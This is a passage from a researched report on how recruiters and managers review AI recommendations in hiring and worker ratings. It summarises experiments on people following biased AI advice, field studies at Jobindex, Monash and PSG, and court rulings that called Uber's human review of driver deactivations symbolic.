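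Participants in the group discussions thought the experiment resembled their work but criticised the choice of characteristics and the way the system presented its advice. Recruiters normally read CVs, not tables listing an applicant's gender and income bracket. Adding up numbers is also a much narrower task than payroll work, and no real jobs depended on the decisions.

### Three candidates out of five

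Wilson and colleagues' experiment had 528 participants, coincidentally the same as the number of applicants in the European experiment. The participants were adults living in the United States who took part through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online research. Each received $8.65 for about 25 minutes.

Participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner, sales engineer, housekeeper and usher, which the researchers divided into high-status and low-status jobs by pay. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. The fifth candidate's CV was for a different occupation and was included partly to check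 that participants were paying attention.

The researchers made the four serious candidates as equally qualified as they could. They used ChatGPT to write eight work histories for each occupation, had 40 other people rate them, and used the four with the most similar ratings. All candidates had men's names.

Participants made their first choice without advice. For the other three vacancies, each candidate had a green tick or a red cross, supposedly from an AI model but actually chosen by the researchers. For one vacancy, the recommendations were neutral, with one tick for a White candidate and one for a candidate of another race. For another, they were moderately biased, at rates the researchers had measured when three language models ranked CVs for the same jobs. These models preferred White candidates roughly three quarters of the time. For the remaining vacancy, the bias was severe, and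 both ticks went to candidates of the same race. Half of the biased conditions reversed the direction, so some participants saw advice against White candidates for high-status jobs and others saw advice in favour of them.

Participants did not know any of this. They believed the researchers wanted to find out whether AI tools make decisions as people do and whether they make hiring more efficient.

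The table shows how often a participant's shortlist of three contained more White candidates than others.

| Advice | Advice favoured White candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
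| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants had no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted slightly only when the bias was severe, and even then their choices for high-status jobs differed from their unaided choices by 40 to 41 percentage points.

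These figures are model estimates from 1,526 choices. The researchers collected 2,300 but dropped 345 in which participants picked the unqualified candidate and another 429 because of an error in the neutral and moderate advice. Inattention is unlikely to explain the remaining choices, since none of them were for the unqualified candidate.

Having a low opinion of the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated it as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it was severely biased against White candidates. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4% when severe bias matched a common stereotype (White candidates for well-paid jobs, others for badly paid ones), but by 49.3% when it went against the stereotype. They seem to have recognised and resisted the stereotypical bias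 but missed the opposite one. Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing also seemed to make a difference, though this is less certain.

### Did recruiters follow biased advice 90% of the time?

Press coverage turned these results into a finding about recruiters. HR Dive said the research examined how AI influences recruiters' decision-making, and HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported that "human reviewers" selected the AI's preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time. The original press release, the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), correctly refers to "528 people".

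The participants were members of the public. The largest group, 39.2%, said that they had "a small amount" of experience in hiring or managing employees. Wilson and colleagues call for studies with experienced recruiters. In their data, people with more hiring experience did not respond differently to the advice, which hints that recruiters might behave similarly. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and few online participants are likely to have screened CVs for a living.

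The 90% figure applies to severely biased advice on high-status jobs, an extreme the researchers chose to see how far people would go. With a bias copied from real models, the figure was closer to 75%. Both figures are based on which race had the majority on the shortlist, not on the share of recommendations that participants accepted.

The format of the task made a majority easy to produce. Anyone who spotted the unqualified candidate had to leave out just one of the other four. If those four were equally good, and two had ticks and two had crosses, the obvious choice was to drop one with a cross. That left both recommended candidates and one who was not recommended, so the shortlist counted as favouring the AI's preferred race.

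It is debatable whether this is automation bias. Participants had no reason to think the advice unreliable, and choosing the recommended one of two equal candidates is not an error in itself. The harm appears only over many vacancies, if the advice keeps favouring people of the same race. No participant saw more than two shortlists with biased advice, so hardly anyone could have noticed a pattern.

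In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers go further, writing that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" traces of AI bias. The experiment shows that people didn't do so when they had four minutes, no warning and no reason to look. The researchers didn't ask them to identify bias, so the experiment can't show that they are unable to. This distinction may matter little to an employer whose recruiters work quickly and without a warning.

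### Why one group followed and the other did not

Both experiments deliberately gave people biased advice about applicants, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Joint Research Centre | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | Members of the public in the United States |
| Applicants | Differed in education, age, income and interview score | Four equally qualified, one clearly unqualified |
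| Bias | Explained in the instructions | Hidden |
| Advice | Grades for each characteristic and overall | A tick or a cross |
| Pay | Partly depended on the chosen applicant's performance | Fixed |
| Choices in line with the advice | About 55% when grades were two steps apart | 85 to 91% when bias was severe |

The most convincing explanation is how similar the applicants were. In the American experiment, almost nothing but the tick distinguished the four serious candidates. The European professionals saw applicants who differed visibly, and could judge them by their own criteria, such as a good interview score. If this explanation is right, recruiters in a real company would follow a tool most closely when applicants are hard to tell apart, which often means those near the cut-off. The earlier French experiment fits this explanation, because wrong advice from software swayed participants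 who evidently also found the two CVs hard to tell apart.

Disclosure probably matters less than one might expect. The European participants knew about the bias and the American participants did not, but this probably does not explain the Europeans' caution, because they followed the fair system no more than the discriminatory one. Any mention of discrimination may have made both European groups wary, including the one told its system was fair. The Joint Research Centre could not test this because its experiment had no third group that used the discriminatory system without a warning.

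Money does not seem to explain the difference. The Europeans' pay depended on the applicant they chose, and following the system's recommendations would have raised it. That should have made them do so more often, but the amounts were small enough to forget.

The form of the advice is a more plausible cause. A tick or a cross gives the reviewer only a recommended decision. The European participants instead had a table of pluses and minuses that also showed how the system reached its overall grade, so they could disagree with it on a particular point, for example because they cared less about income. They had also just written down their own preferences, which may have made them reluctant to drop those criteria. The Americans had not done this, and had about a minute for each serious CV.

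Being a professional is unlikely to be the main reason. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were at least as experienced as the European participants and still followed most of the advice they received, which was as simple as the ticks in the American experiment. Neither bias experiment varied the format, the similarity of the applicants or the warning on its own, so this comparison can only suggest which of them matters most.

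### Noticing a bias

Other experiments suggest when people resist biased advice. Wilson and colleagues describe the work of Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) as the closest to their own. In that study, 260 participants judged 520 hiring scenarios with advice that favoured either German or Turkish candidates, and they relied on the advice less when they noticed that it was biased. The European experiment shows that noticing bias is different from being warned about it, and people who notice may have been more sceptical from the start. In an experiment by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, only people who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI system.

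Together with the American participants who resisted only the stereotypical bias, this suggests that people are better at catching a prejudice they already know. A tool that scores women lower for engineering jobs may well arouse suspicion. But scoring Ana lower because she wrote "salary administration" matches no stereotype, and neither does preferring applicants from certain postcodes. If the postcode preference happens to disadvantage an ethnic group, a recruiter who has learned to look for sexism and racism in individual recommendations may still miss it.

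People who notice bias also do not always act on it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), who found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. The researchers attribute this to obedience to authority. People who follow an instruction tend to hold whoever gave it responsible, and a recommendation from the company's own software can have a similar effect.

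An older experiment shows that the bias of the advice doesn't reliably predict the bias of the final decisions. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), Peng and colleagues had people pick candidates for an occupation from short biographies, with or without help from one of several language-processing models. Better models made people more accurate, but some models reduced the gender bias in the joint choices and others increased it. An employer that has tested only its software for bias doesn't know how biased its recruiters' decisions will be when they use it. It also can't assume that the software's bias will add to the recruiters' own, because the European professionals, who favoured women when they worked alone, became more balanced with a system that favoured men.

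## Evidence from live recruitment

Researchers have used employers' records of whom they contacted, interviewed and hired to study whether recruiters' choices lead to fairer hiring and better hires than an AI system's recommendations would.

### The AI list at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also works as a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and write to people who seem suitable for a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI model has first given them a list of 100 candidates, based on a comparison of the text of the advert with the text of each CV. Recruiters can use this list or skip it and search for themselves. The search results hide names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

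*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Mesut Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Toine Bogers, analyses 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters consulted the AI list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. They contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy.

Kaya and Bogers measured fairness with a parity ratio, which is the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted divided by the same share for men. They counted only CVs online at the time. For example, if the database holds 1,000 women and 2,000 men, and recruiters contact 40 women and 100 men, the rates are 4% and 5% and the ratio is 0.8. Where candidates had not stated their gender, they inferred it from first names. The trends were the same when they used only CVs with a stated gender.

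To estimate what would happen without recruiters, the researchers selected the top candidates from each AI list, taking as many as the recruiter had contacted for that vacancy.

| Candidates | Parity ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, if Jobindex contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the AI list after review | 0.791 |
| Contacted through manual search alone, AI list skipped | 0.813 |
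| Contacted through manual search after consulting the AI list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted where the recruiter consulted the AI list | 0.854 |

If Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, it would have contacted women at about 70% of the rate for men. Recruiters who reviewed the list raised this to 79%, but those who skipped it and searched for themselves reached 81%. The ratio was highest in searches that recruiters ran after looking at the list. These searches also supplied most of the people contacted in these vacancies, as the averages imply that only about a quarter came from the list.

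The parity ratio was 0.650 among the people recruiters viewed on the AI list and 0.791 among those they contacted from it, so recruiters contacted the women they viewed about 22% more often than the men. The same calculation gives 18% for manual search alone and 16% for searches after the list. Recruiters shifted the balance towards women by a similar amount each time, so the final ratio depended heavily on the share of women among the candidates they viewed.

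It is unclear why recruiters favoured women whose gender the search results hid. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not. The women on the list may also have been better candidates than the men. The researchers suspect that the model learned a bias against women from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, a woman had to match the vacancy better than a man to get the same rank, and a recruiter who read both CVs carefully would choose her more often.

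### Whether the list made the searches fairer

Kaya and Bogers conclude that AI and recruiters do better together than separately, because the ratio averaged 0.854 when recruiters consulted the list and 0.813 when they did not. The difference between these averages is 0.041, although the paper's text gives it as 0.063. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start.

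The vacancies where recruiters consulted the AI's recommendations seem to have differed from those where they did not. The top of the AI's list had a parity ratio of 0.710 in the vacancies where recruiters consulted it and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. This difference of about 0.03 arose before any recruiter had chosen a candidate. Much of the apparent benefit of combining AI and manual search may therefore come from the kind of vacancy for which recruiters consult the list.

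The ratio also rose over time in the vacancies where recruiters used the AI list, which the researchers attribute to recruiters' growing familiarity with its strengths and weaknesses. However, the ratio also rose at the top of the list itself, although nobody had retrained the model. A change in the CV database could have caused both trends.

The ratio compares women and men in the whole database, without adjusting for qualifications. If most electricians with a CV on Jobindex are men, even a fair search for an electrician will reach few women. The researchers also compared the people recruiters contacted with the CVs in the same job category. Women were overrepresented in only 13 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where women account for 64% of the CVs, but 1.39 for executive management. The type of work therefore doesn't explain the whole imbalance,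 though differences in experience within a category might. Kaya and Bogers did not break these figures down by whether the AI or manual search had found the candidates.

Being contacted by a recruiter is also far from being hired, and Jobindex does not know whom its clients hired. It does know how candidates replied, and the share of positive replies was very slightly higher in vacancies with a higher parity ratio. Contacting more women therefore does not seem to have reduced candidates' interest. Only Kaya had access to the data, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check, although the results are hardly favourable to his employer's AI.

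### Giving evaluators an AI score

At Jobindex, the recruiters' choices were fairer than the AI's, but two field experiments in the technology sector found that AI helped to correct a human bias. In the first, described in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job and told applicants at random that either AI or a hiring team would assess them. Telling applicants that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates by 36%, because more women and fewer men finished the application.

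In the second experiment, people who hire in the technology sector evaluated these applications. The researchers varied whether the evaluators saw names, which reveal gender, and whether they saw a score from a commercial AI tool. Evaluators who saw names but no score rated women substantially lower than men. This gap disappeared when they didn't see names, and also when they saw both the names and the AI score.

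The evaluators' willingness to use the score made their ratings fairer here, whereas in the laboratory studies it had helped spread biased advice. The benefit depends on how biased the tool is compared with the people who use it. Avery and colleagues estimate that their tool would have led to less diversity than hiring without AI only if it had been substantially biased against women. That margin is wide partly because the evaluators were already so biased, and it would be narrower for recruiters like those at Jobindex, who tended to pick women from the candidates they saw. Hiding the names, without using any AI, also closed the gap in ratings.

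Combining both experiments, the researchers calculate that AI raised the share of women at the 90th percentile of the ratings by 160%. This is evidence about which candidates get ahead, but not about whether they would have been good at the job.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The classic study of whether overrides lead to better hires predates today's AI. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. Software rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red based on their answers. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whom they wanted. New workers stayed about 15% longer after the companies adopted the test.

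The researchers then looked at how often managers hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overrode the test most often ended up with workers who left sooner. Green applicants whom managers first passed over and hired later also stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. An override may be sensible, because a manager can notice things in an interview that a test misses, but if this were the usual reason, the workers of managers who overrode the test most often should have stayed at least as long as other workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overrode the test out of bias or error, and not only because they knew more.

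How long someone stays is only part of what makes a good hire. If customers like a worker, a manager may accept that she will leave after eight months. The managers who overrode the test most may also have run workplaces that people were more eager to leave. But in jobs with such high turnover, an employer would care a good deal about how long people stay.

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes an experiment at a company that used a model trained on its earlier hiring to choose applicants for interview. For a random share of applicants, the model's choice replaced the human screeners' decision. The candidates the model picked were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, 18% more likely to accept it, and more productive once hired.

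Cowgill also explains how a model can improve on the screeners it learns from. If screeners are inconsistent, they will by chance interview some applicants of a kind they usually reject, and the model can learn from those who do well. If they always reject such applicants, the model has no successes to learn from and will repeat their bias. A payroll clerk like Ana, who used the wrong vocabulary, would benefit from such a model only if screeners had occasionally interviewed people like her.

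In this experiment, the model's choice took effect without a screener's approval. Avery and colleagues cite other research in which AI helped less or not at all when its output only informed a human decision.

### Recruiters and AI scoring the same interviews

A recent experiment from Monash University avoids one weakness of these older studies, in which the employer learns nothing more about the people it turns away. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had AI and recruiters score the same applicants, then checked how all of them were doing about a year later, whatever their scores. Three of the four researchers also ran the 2024 experiments.

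The researchers advertised jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators. Applicants recorded answers to five standard questions, with up to two minutes for each. A widely used commercial tool scored the transcripts, and four experienced evaluators from a recruitment firm scored the audio or video recordings on the same criteria. The evaluators did not see the AI's scores or know that they were in an experiment. The analysis covers 1,019 interviews. For about 80% of the applicants, the researchers later found a LinkedIn profile that showed their employment.

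The AI's and the recruiters' scores correlated only moderately (0.43). The table shows how many percentage points more likely an outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. The last two columns come from a calculation that includes both scores, so they show what each score predicts beyond the other.

| Outcome after about a year | AI score alone | Recruiter's score alone | AI score, given the recruiter's | Recruiter's score, given the AI's |
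|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Employed, if unemployed before | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 | 7.7 | −4.0 |

The last column matters most for overrides. If recruiters noticed things that the AI missed, applicants whom they rated highly should have done better than others with the same AI score. The results show little sign of this. For a new job or role, the estimate is 0.9 points, with a range of about −3 to 5. Letting these evaluators correct the AI's scores would probably not have improved the choice of applicants on average. But the experiment did not test overrides directly. A recruiter who sees the score might disagree with it only when she is fairly sure, and those disagreements could be more accurate than her ratings in general.

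The AI's advantage in predicting employment is less certain than the researchers' summary suggests in calling it "substantially better". For the two outcomes they had registered in advance, the difference between the AI and recruiters was significant only at the 10% level. The difference was clear only for senior job titles, an outcome they added later. Both also predicted poorly, with the AI score accounting for 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role and the recruiters' score for 0.6%.

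A new job within a year is also an indirect measure of quality, since it doesn't show how well someone works, and some people change jobs because the old one went badly. The interview platform's customers included more than 60% of the Fortune 100, so some applicants may have been hired by an employer using the same tool. In that case, the AI score would partly predict the applicant's score from the same tool elsewhere.

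The researchers found several habits that may have made the evaluators' scores less useful. The evaluators' ratings of later questions closely followed their rating of the first, while the AI's ratings varied more from question to question. The evaluators' scores tended to rise during the day, and the later scores were less closely related to whether applicants found a new job. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which makes it harder to tell applicants apart. The study had only four evaluators, so these findings may not apply to all recruiters.

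The AI tool's developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Its advantage may therefore lie largely in applying the experts' combined standards consistently throughout the day. A recruiter who departs from its score is in effect disagreeing with the combined judgement of several experts.

The recruiters put men in their top quarter at a higher rate than women, and the AI did the opposite. Men made up 59% of the interviewed applicants, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Women's selection rate was therefore about 0.84 times men's for the recruiters and 1.54 times men's for the AI. The researchers stress that the AI would have produced a more diverse shortlist, but its selection rates were also further from equal. If the AI's ratings were more accurate, the women may have interviewed better. The AI also rated Black and Hispanic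 applicants higher than the recruiters did.

The employer lost more applicants to the interview format than any reviewer could have recovered. Among those invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% who took part when invited to a live video call. In a comparison group who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Telling applicants that AI would assess them did not reliably change this gap, so the experiment did not reproduce the encouraging effect on women that the researchers had found in 2024.

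### When AI interviews and people decide

AI can also gather information about applicants and leave the whole decision to a recruiter. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

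The voice agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was AI. It did not score or recommend anyone. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer, whether the voice agent or a person had conducted the interview.

| Share of all applicants who | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
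|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%, all statistically significant. In a survey after the experiment, 48% of the firm's recruiters who answered predicted lower retention after AI-led interviews, and only 13% predicted higher.

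The retention figure counts everyone who applied, but among those who started the job, 82% in both groups were still there after a month. The AI interviews led to more hires, but those hires did not stay longer than the others. Part of the gain may come from speed, since AI-led interviews took place much sooner and applicants in this industry often apply to several recruitment firms at once.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the additional offers mainly to better information. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. The recruiters also more often ended an interview early because an applicant did not meet a requirement. Technical failures occurred in 7% of the AI's interviews, and applicants refused to continue with the AI in another 5%.

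Recruiters gave less weight to interview scores when the AI had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came to a recruitment site in person, those whom the AI had interviewed received slightly higher interview scores, 2.01 against 1.90 out of 3. But a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 4.4 percentage points after an AI interview, compared with 9.1 points after an interview by a recruiter. Recruiters relied more on the language test after AI interviews. The shift was smaller, though still significant, after the researchers allowed for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs.

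This could be a form of algorithm aversion, but the recruiters also had only a recording and a transcript of these applicants' interviews, whereas they had spoken to the people they interviewed themselves. The experiment had no group in which one recruiter assessed an interview that another had conducted, so it can't separate distrust of AI from distrust of second-hand information. It also doesn't show whether relying more on the test led to better decisions.

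The study shows that recruiters can work well with AI that gathers information without making a recommendation. If the AI had also scored the applicants, the recruiters might have given the scores too much weight or too little, as in the earlier experiments. The result is also specific to entry-level jobs with high turnover, where the employer mainly needs to know whether an applicant is good enough. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

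### The argument for removing the reviewer

These studies give some support to Collins's advice that people should stay out of simple prediction tasks. Employers can later check the answers to some hiring questions, such as whether a call-centre worker will stay for six months, and a system tested on many past workers can answer them more consistently than a recruiter can. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse than their better system would have done alone, and the managers who most often overruled the hiring test got workers who left sooner. On this view, a reviewer takes time and makes the decisions worse.

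A common reply is that people have information the system lacks, for example that "salary administration" means payroll. Hoffman, Kahn and Li show only that managers' overrides did not make good use of such knowledge on average, not that managers never have it. The Monash evaluators had little chance to use any because they judged applicants on the interview alone. In the same experiment, a score based on applicants' CVs predicted who would find a new job even after the researchers took both interview scores into account. Different software produced that score, so the result supports using more sources of information but not necessarily a human reviewer.

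The recruiter's knowledge of payroll can also improve the system. Overriding Ana's score helps only Ana, but if the recruiter tells the provider that the two terms mean the same thing, the next version can score later applicants correctly. The case for having someone review each application is stronger when the missing information concerns only one applicant, such as the reason for a gap in a CV.

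Errors that fall on one group are another reason not to rely on average accuracy. At Jobindex, automatically contacting the AI's top candidates would have lowered the parity ratio from 0.854 to 0.710 in vacancies where recruiters consulted the list. But reviewers do not always make the result fairer. In the 2024 technology experiment, the evaluators were biased against women until they saw the AI's scores, and in the Monash experiment, the recruiters' shortlist contained a smaller share of women than the applicant pool. An employer would have to measure the selection rates of both the system and its recruiters to know which is fairer.

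Accountability would be a reason for human oversight even if reviewers never improved a decision. Someone has to be able to explain to Ana why she was turned down, hear her objection and reverse the decision. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions protect this interest, and software cannot take responsibility for an unlawful rejection. A head of HR can answer for the choice of tool and the cut-off, and a recruiter can reconsider the cases that applicants contest, so accountability does not require a person to predict how well each applicant will do. Applicants do not get a real second look from a recruiter who moves candidates on "almost blindly", like the one in Surati and colleagues' interviews, even though the employer then has someone to blame.

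The argument for removing the reviewer is therefore most convincing when the outcome is easy to measure, the system has been tested on it and applicants can still reach a person. Few vacancies meet all three conditions. A good payroll clerk has to be accurate, discreet about colleagues' salaries and able to follow changes in the law, and a single score may cover only part of that. The Monash researchers could also use LinkedIn to follow applicants with low scores, but a company that rejects Ana is unlikely to follow her career.

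## Human review of AI in worker evaluation

A manager who reviews a rating has a better chance than Ana's recruiter of discovering that the software was wrong, because employers follow their employees' careers. The manager can watch the person work, ask colleagues and see whether the score changes next month. But she may also have her own reasons to leave a wrong rating alone.

### How reviewing a worker differs from reviewing an applicant

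A manager can use what she knows about a worker to discount a score, which a recruiter reading a stranger's CV cannot do, though her relationship with the worker may also distort her judgement. Ana got one score, while a worker may get one every month. Repeated scores help a reviewer only if their errors are independent. If software wrongly flagged 5% of good workers each month and the errors were independent, about one good worker in 8,000 would be flagged in all of any three consecutive months. But if a courier is slow because his district has more stairs, the same error returns every month. The third flag then adds no information about him, though a manager could easily take it as confirmation.

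Workers also change their behavior when they know they are being scored. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by the campaign group Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A manager who looks only at low-scoring workers would miss this, because accepting the rides protected the drivers' scores.

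A worker can lose a bonus, a promotion or a job because of a wrong rating. The damage often builds up in small steps, such as a note on file or a worse shift, and each may seem too minor for a careful review.

A worker can explain a bad score, unlike Ana, who never learns why she dropped off the list. But he has to know the score exists, and he may hesitate to contradict the person who decides his holidays and pay.

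The same software may also rate the manager, giving her motives that don't depend on whether her workers' ratings are right. If her bonus depends on her team's average, she has a reason to put pressure on slow workers, regardless of why they are slow. If her superiors can see how many of the system's warnings she dismisses, she has a reason to dismiss few. And if good ratings for her team make her look like a good manager, she may raise them.

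### From a flag to a warning

In an invented case, Jonas answers calls for an insurance company. Software counts how many calls each agent completes per hour and flags anyone who stays more than 25% below the team average for four weeks. Everyone on the team, including Jonas, takes about 5 minutes to answer a simple question and about 15 to handle a disputed claim. One in ten of his colleagues' calls is a disputed claim, so their calls average 6 minutes and they complete 10 an hour. Because Jonas is experienced, the company routes the difficult calls to him. Half of his calls are disputed claims, so his calls average 10 minutes and he completes 6 an hour.

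He handles both kinds of call at the same speed as his colleagues, but his score is 40% below theirs. His team leader, Petra, receives the flag with a draft warning letter. The table shows where someone's assessment might change the outcome.

| Step | What someone could assess | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| The software logs Jonas's calls | Whether the log covers all his work | Time spent on training, paperwork and technical faults |
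| It compares him with the team | Whether the comparison is fair | Calls by type, and the usual time for each |
| Petra sees the flag | Whether the score reflects how he works | The same breakdown, and what she knows of his duties |
| She talks to him | Whether his explanation is correct | His account, and records to check it against |
| She sends or drops the warning | Whether a warning is a suitable response | Alternatives, such as a different target or fewer disputed claims |
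| HR later considers the warning for his bonus | Whether the warning was justified | Petra's reasons, and the original call data |

Petra could spend an hour on the flag without making a real assessment if she checks only the arithmetic, since 6 calls an hour is 40% below 10. She needs to know what types of calls Jonas handled, and if her screen shows only the total, she has to know to ask for the breakdown. With it, she can work out that a typical colleague would also complete 6 an hour with the same mix of calls. If Jonas had completed only 4, the flag would have been right, and the same check would have given her a sound reason to act on it.

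Talking to Jonas is the easiest way to find this out, provided the conversation takes place before the warning and Petra is free to drop the flag. If she hands him the finished letter and asks for his comments, she can't correct a mistake without admitting she made one. By the time HR looks at his bonus, his file may contain two flags and a warning, all caused by the way the company routes its calls, even though they look like three separate pieces of evidence.

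Reviewers sometimes don't know why a worker was absent. Simet and Bacciarelli write that in 2020 a court in Bologna found Deliveroo's system unlawful because it reduced riders' access to shifts when they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A reviewer who saw only the attendance record would have confirmed these penalties.

### What managers and workers report

There is much less evidence on how managers treat AI ratings of workers than on how recruiters treat AI recommendations. The hiring studies recorded thousands of decisions along with the AI advice given for each, and some followed the applicants afterwards. The evidence on managers comes mostly from surveys about which tools they have and what they think of them. These surveys do not measure how often managers follow the ratings or whether managers' changes make the ratings more accurate.

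The broadest of these surveys is the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), which asked managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. More than 6,000 mid-level managers took part, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a commentary by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

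According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, tools for evaluating performance were highly prevalent only in the United States. In France, 40% of managers said that their firm provided such tools, compared with 27% in Italy and 11% in Japan. Whether a firm provides a tool is little indication of how much weight its managers give it.

Managers often thought the software improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. But they also complained that accountability was unclear, that the tools' logic was hard to follow, and that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. The difficulty of following the logic matters most for review, because Petra can't tell that Jonas's score ignores the type of call if she doesn't know how the software calculates it.

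Managers' belief that their decisions had improved is weak evidence that they did. In the French hiring experiments, people's stated trust in software poorly predicted how they used its advice. Managers also rarely see how a different decision would have turned out. Trade unions drew a different conclusion from the same survey, calling the adoption rates "alarming" and the protections inadequate.

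Workers often know less about these tools than their managers do. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, an undated article by a European federation of service workers' unions, reports a survey of about 1,400 workers, with the headline that one in three are "left in the dark". The federation has an interest in this result, and people who answer a union's survey may not be typical. The Joint Research Centre's much larger survey of workers measured how common digital monitoring is, but not whether managers ever correct what it records.

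Some evidence on wrongly flagged workers comes from platform work, in which an app assigns jobs such as deliveries or taxi rides. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those said that they were later cleared of wrongdoing. If these accounts are accurate, about one in seven of the workers surveyed had lost access to their work by mistake. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the later clearances suggest that in many cases someone could have found the mistake before the worker lost income.

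### Why an Amsterdam court called Uber's review symbolic

The best-documented dispute about human review of decisions on workers concerns drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked GDPR cases brought by drivers, most of them from the United Kingdom, who wanted to know how the companies' software had used their data. Their right to this information depended partly on whether a person had really been involved in the decisions, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

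In one of the Uber cases, the company had deactivated the drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a good deal of income, and WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, notes that there was no personal contact. Uber replied that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today, a British HR magazine. In the first round of the case, Uber had said that members of a risk team examined the software's fraud signals and that two of them had to agree before a driver was permanently excluded.

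The lower court had accepted that these decisions were not solely automated, but the appeal court ruled that they were. On the facts, it found the human reviews to be not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the London barristers' chambers of Jacob Turner, who had assisted the drivers' lawyer.

Having two reviewers could not make up for the information they lacked. Two employees who see the same fraud signal and never hear from the driver are likely to agree with each other and accept the software's result. A driver accused of taking a detour to inflate a fare might have been avoiding a closed road, and unless the trip data show the closure, the reviewers can learn of it only from the driver.

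In Ola's case, by contrast, the lower court had already found in March 2021 that drivers were subject to automated decision-making, and their lawyer said this was the first such finding for workers that he knew of, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). Ola's decisions included deductions from drivers' pay. The appeal court ordered both companies to tell drivers more about how automated decisions affected them.

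The rulings required Uber to give the drivers information but did not restore their accounts. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand and challenge the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision.

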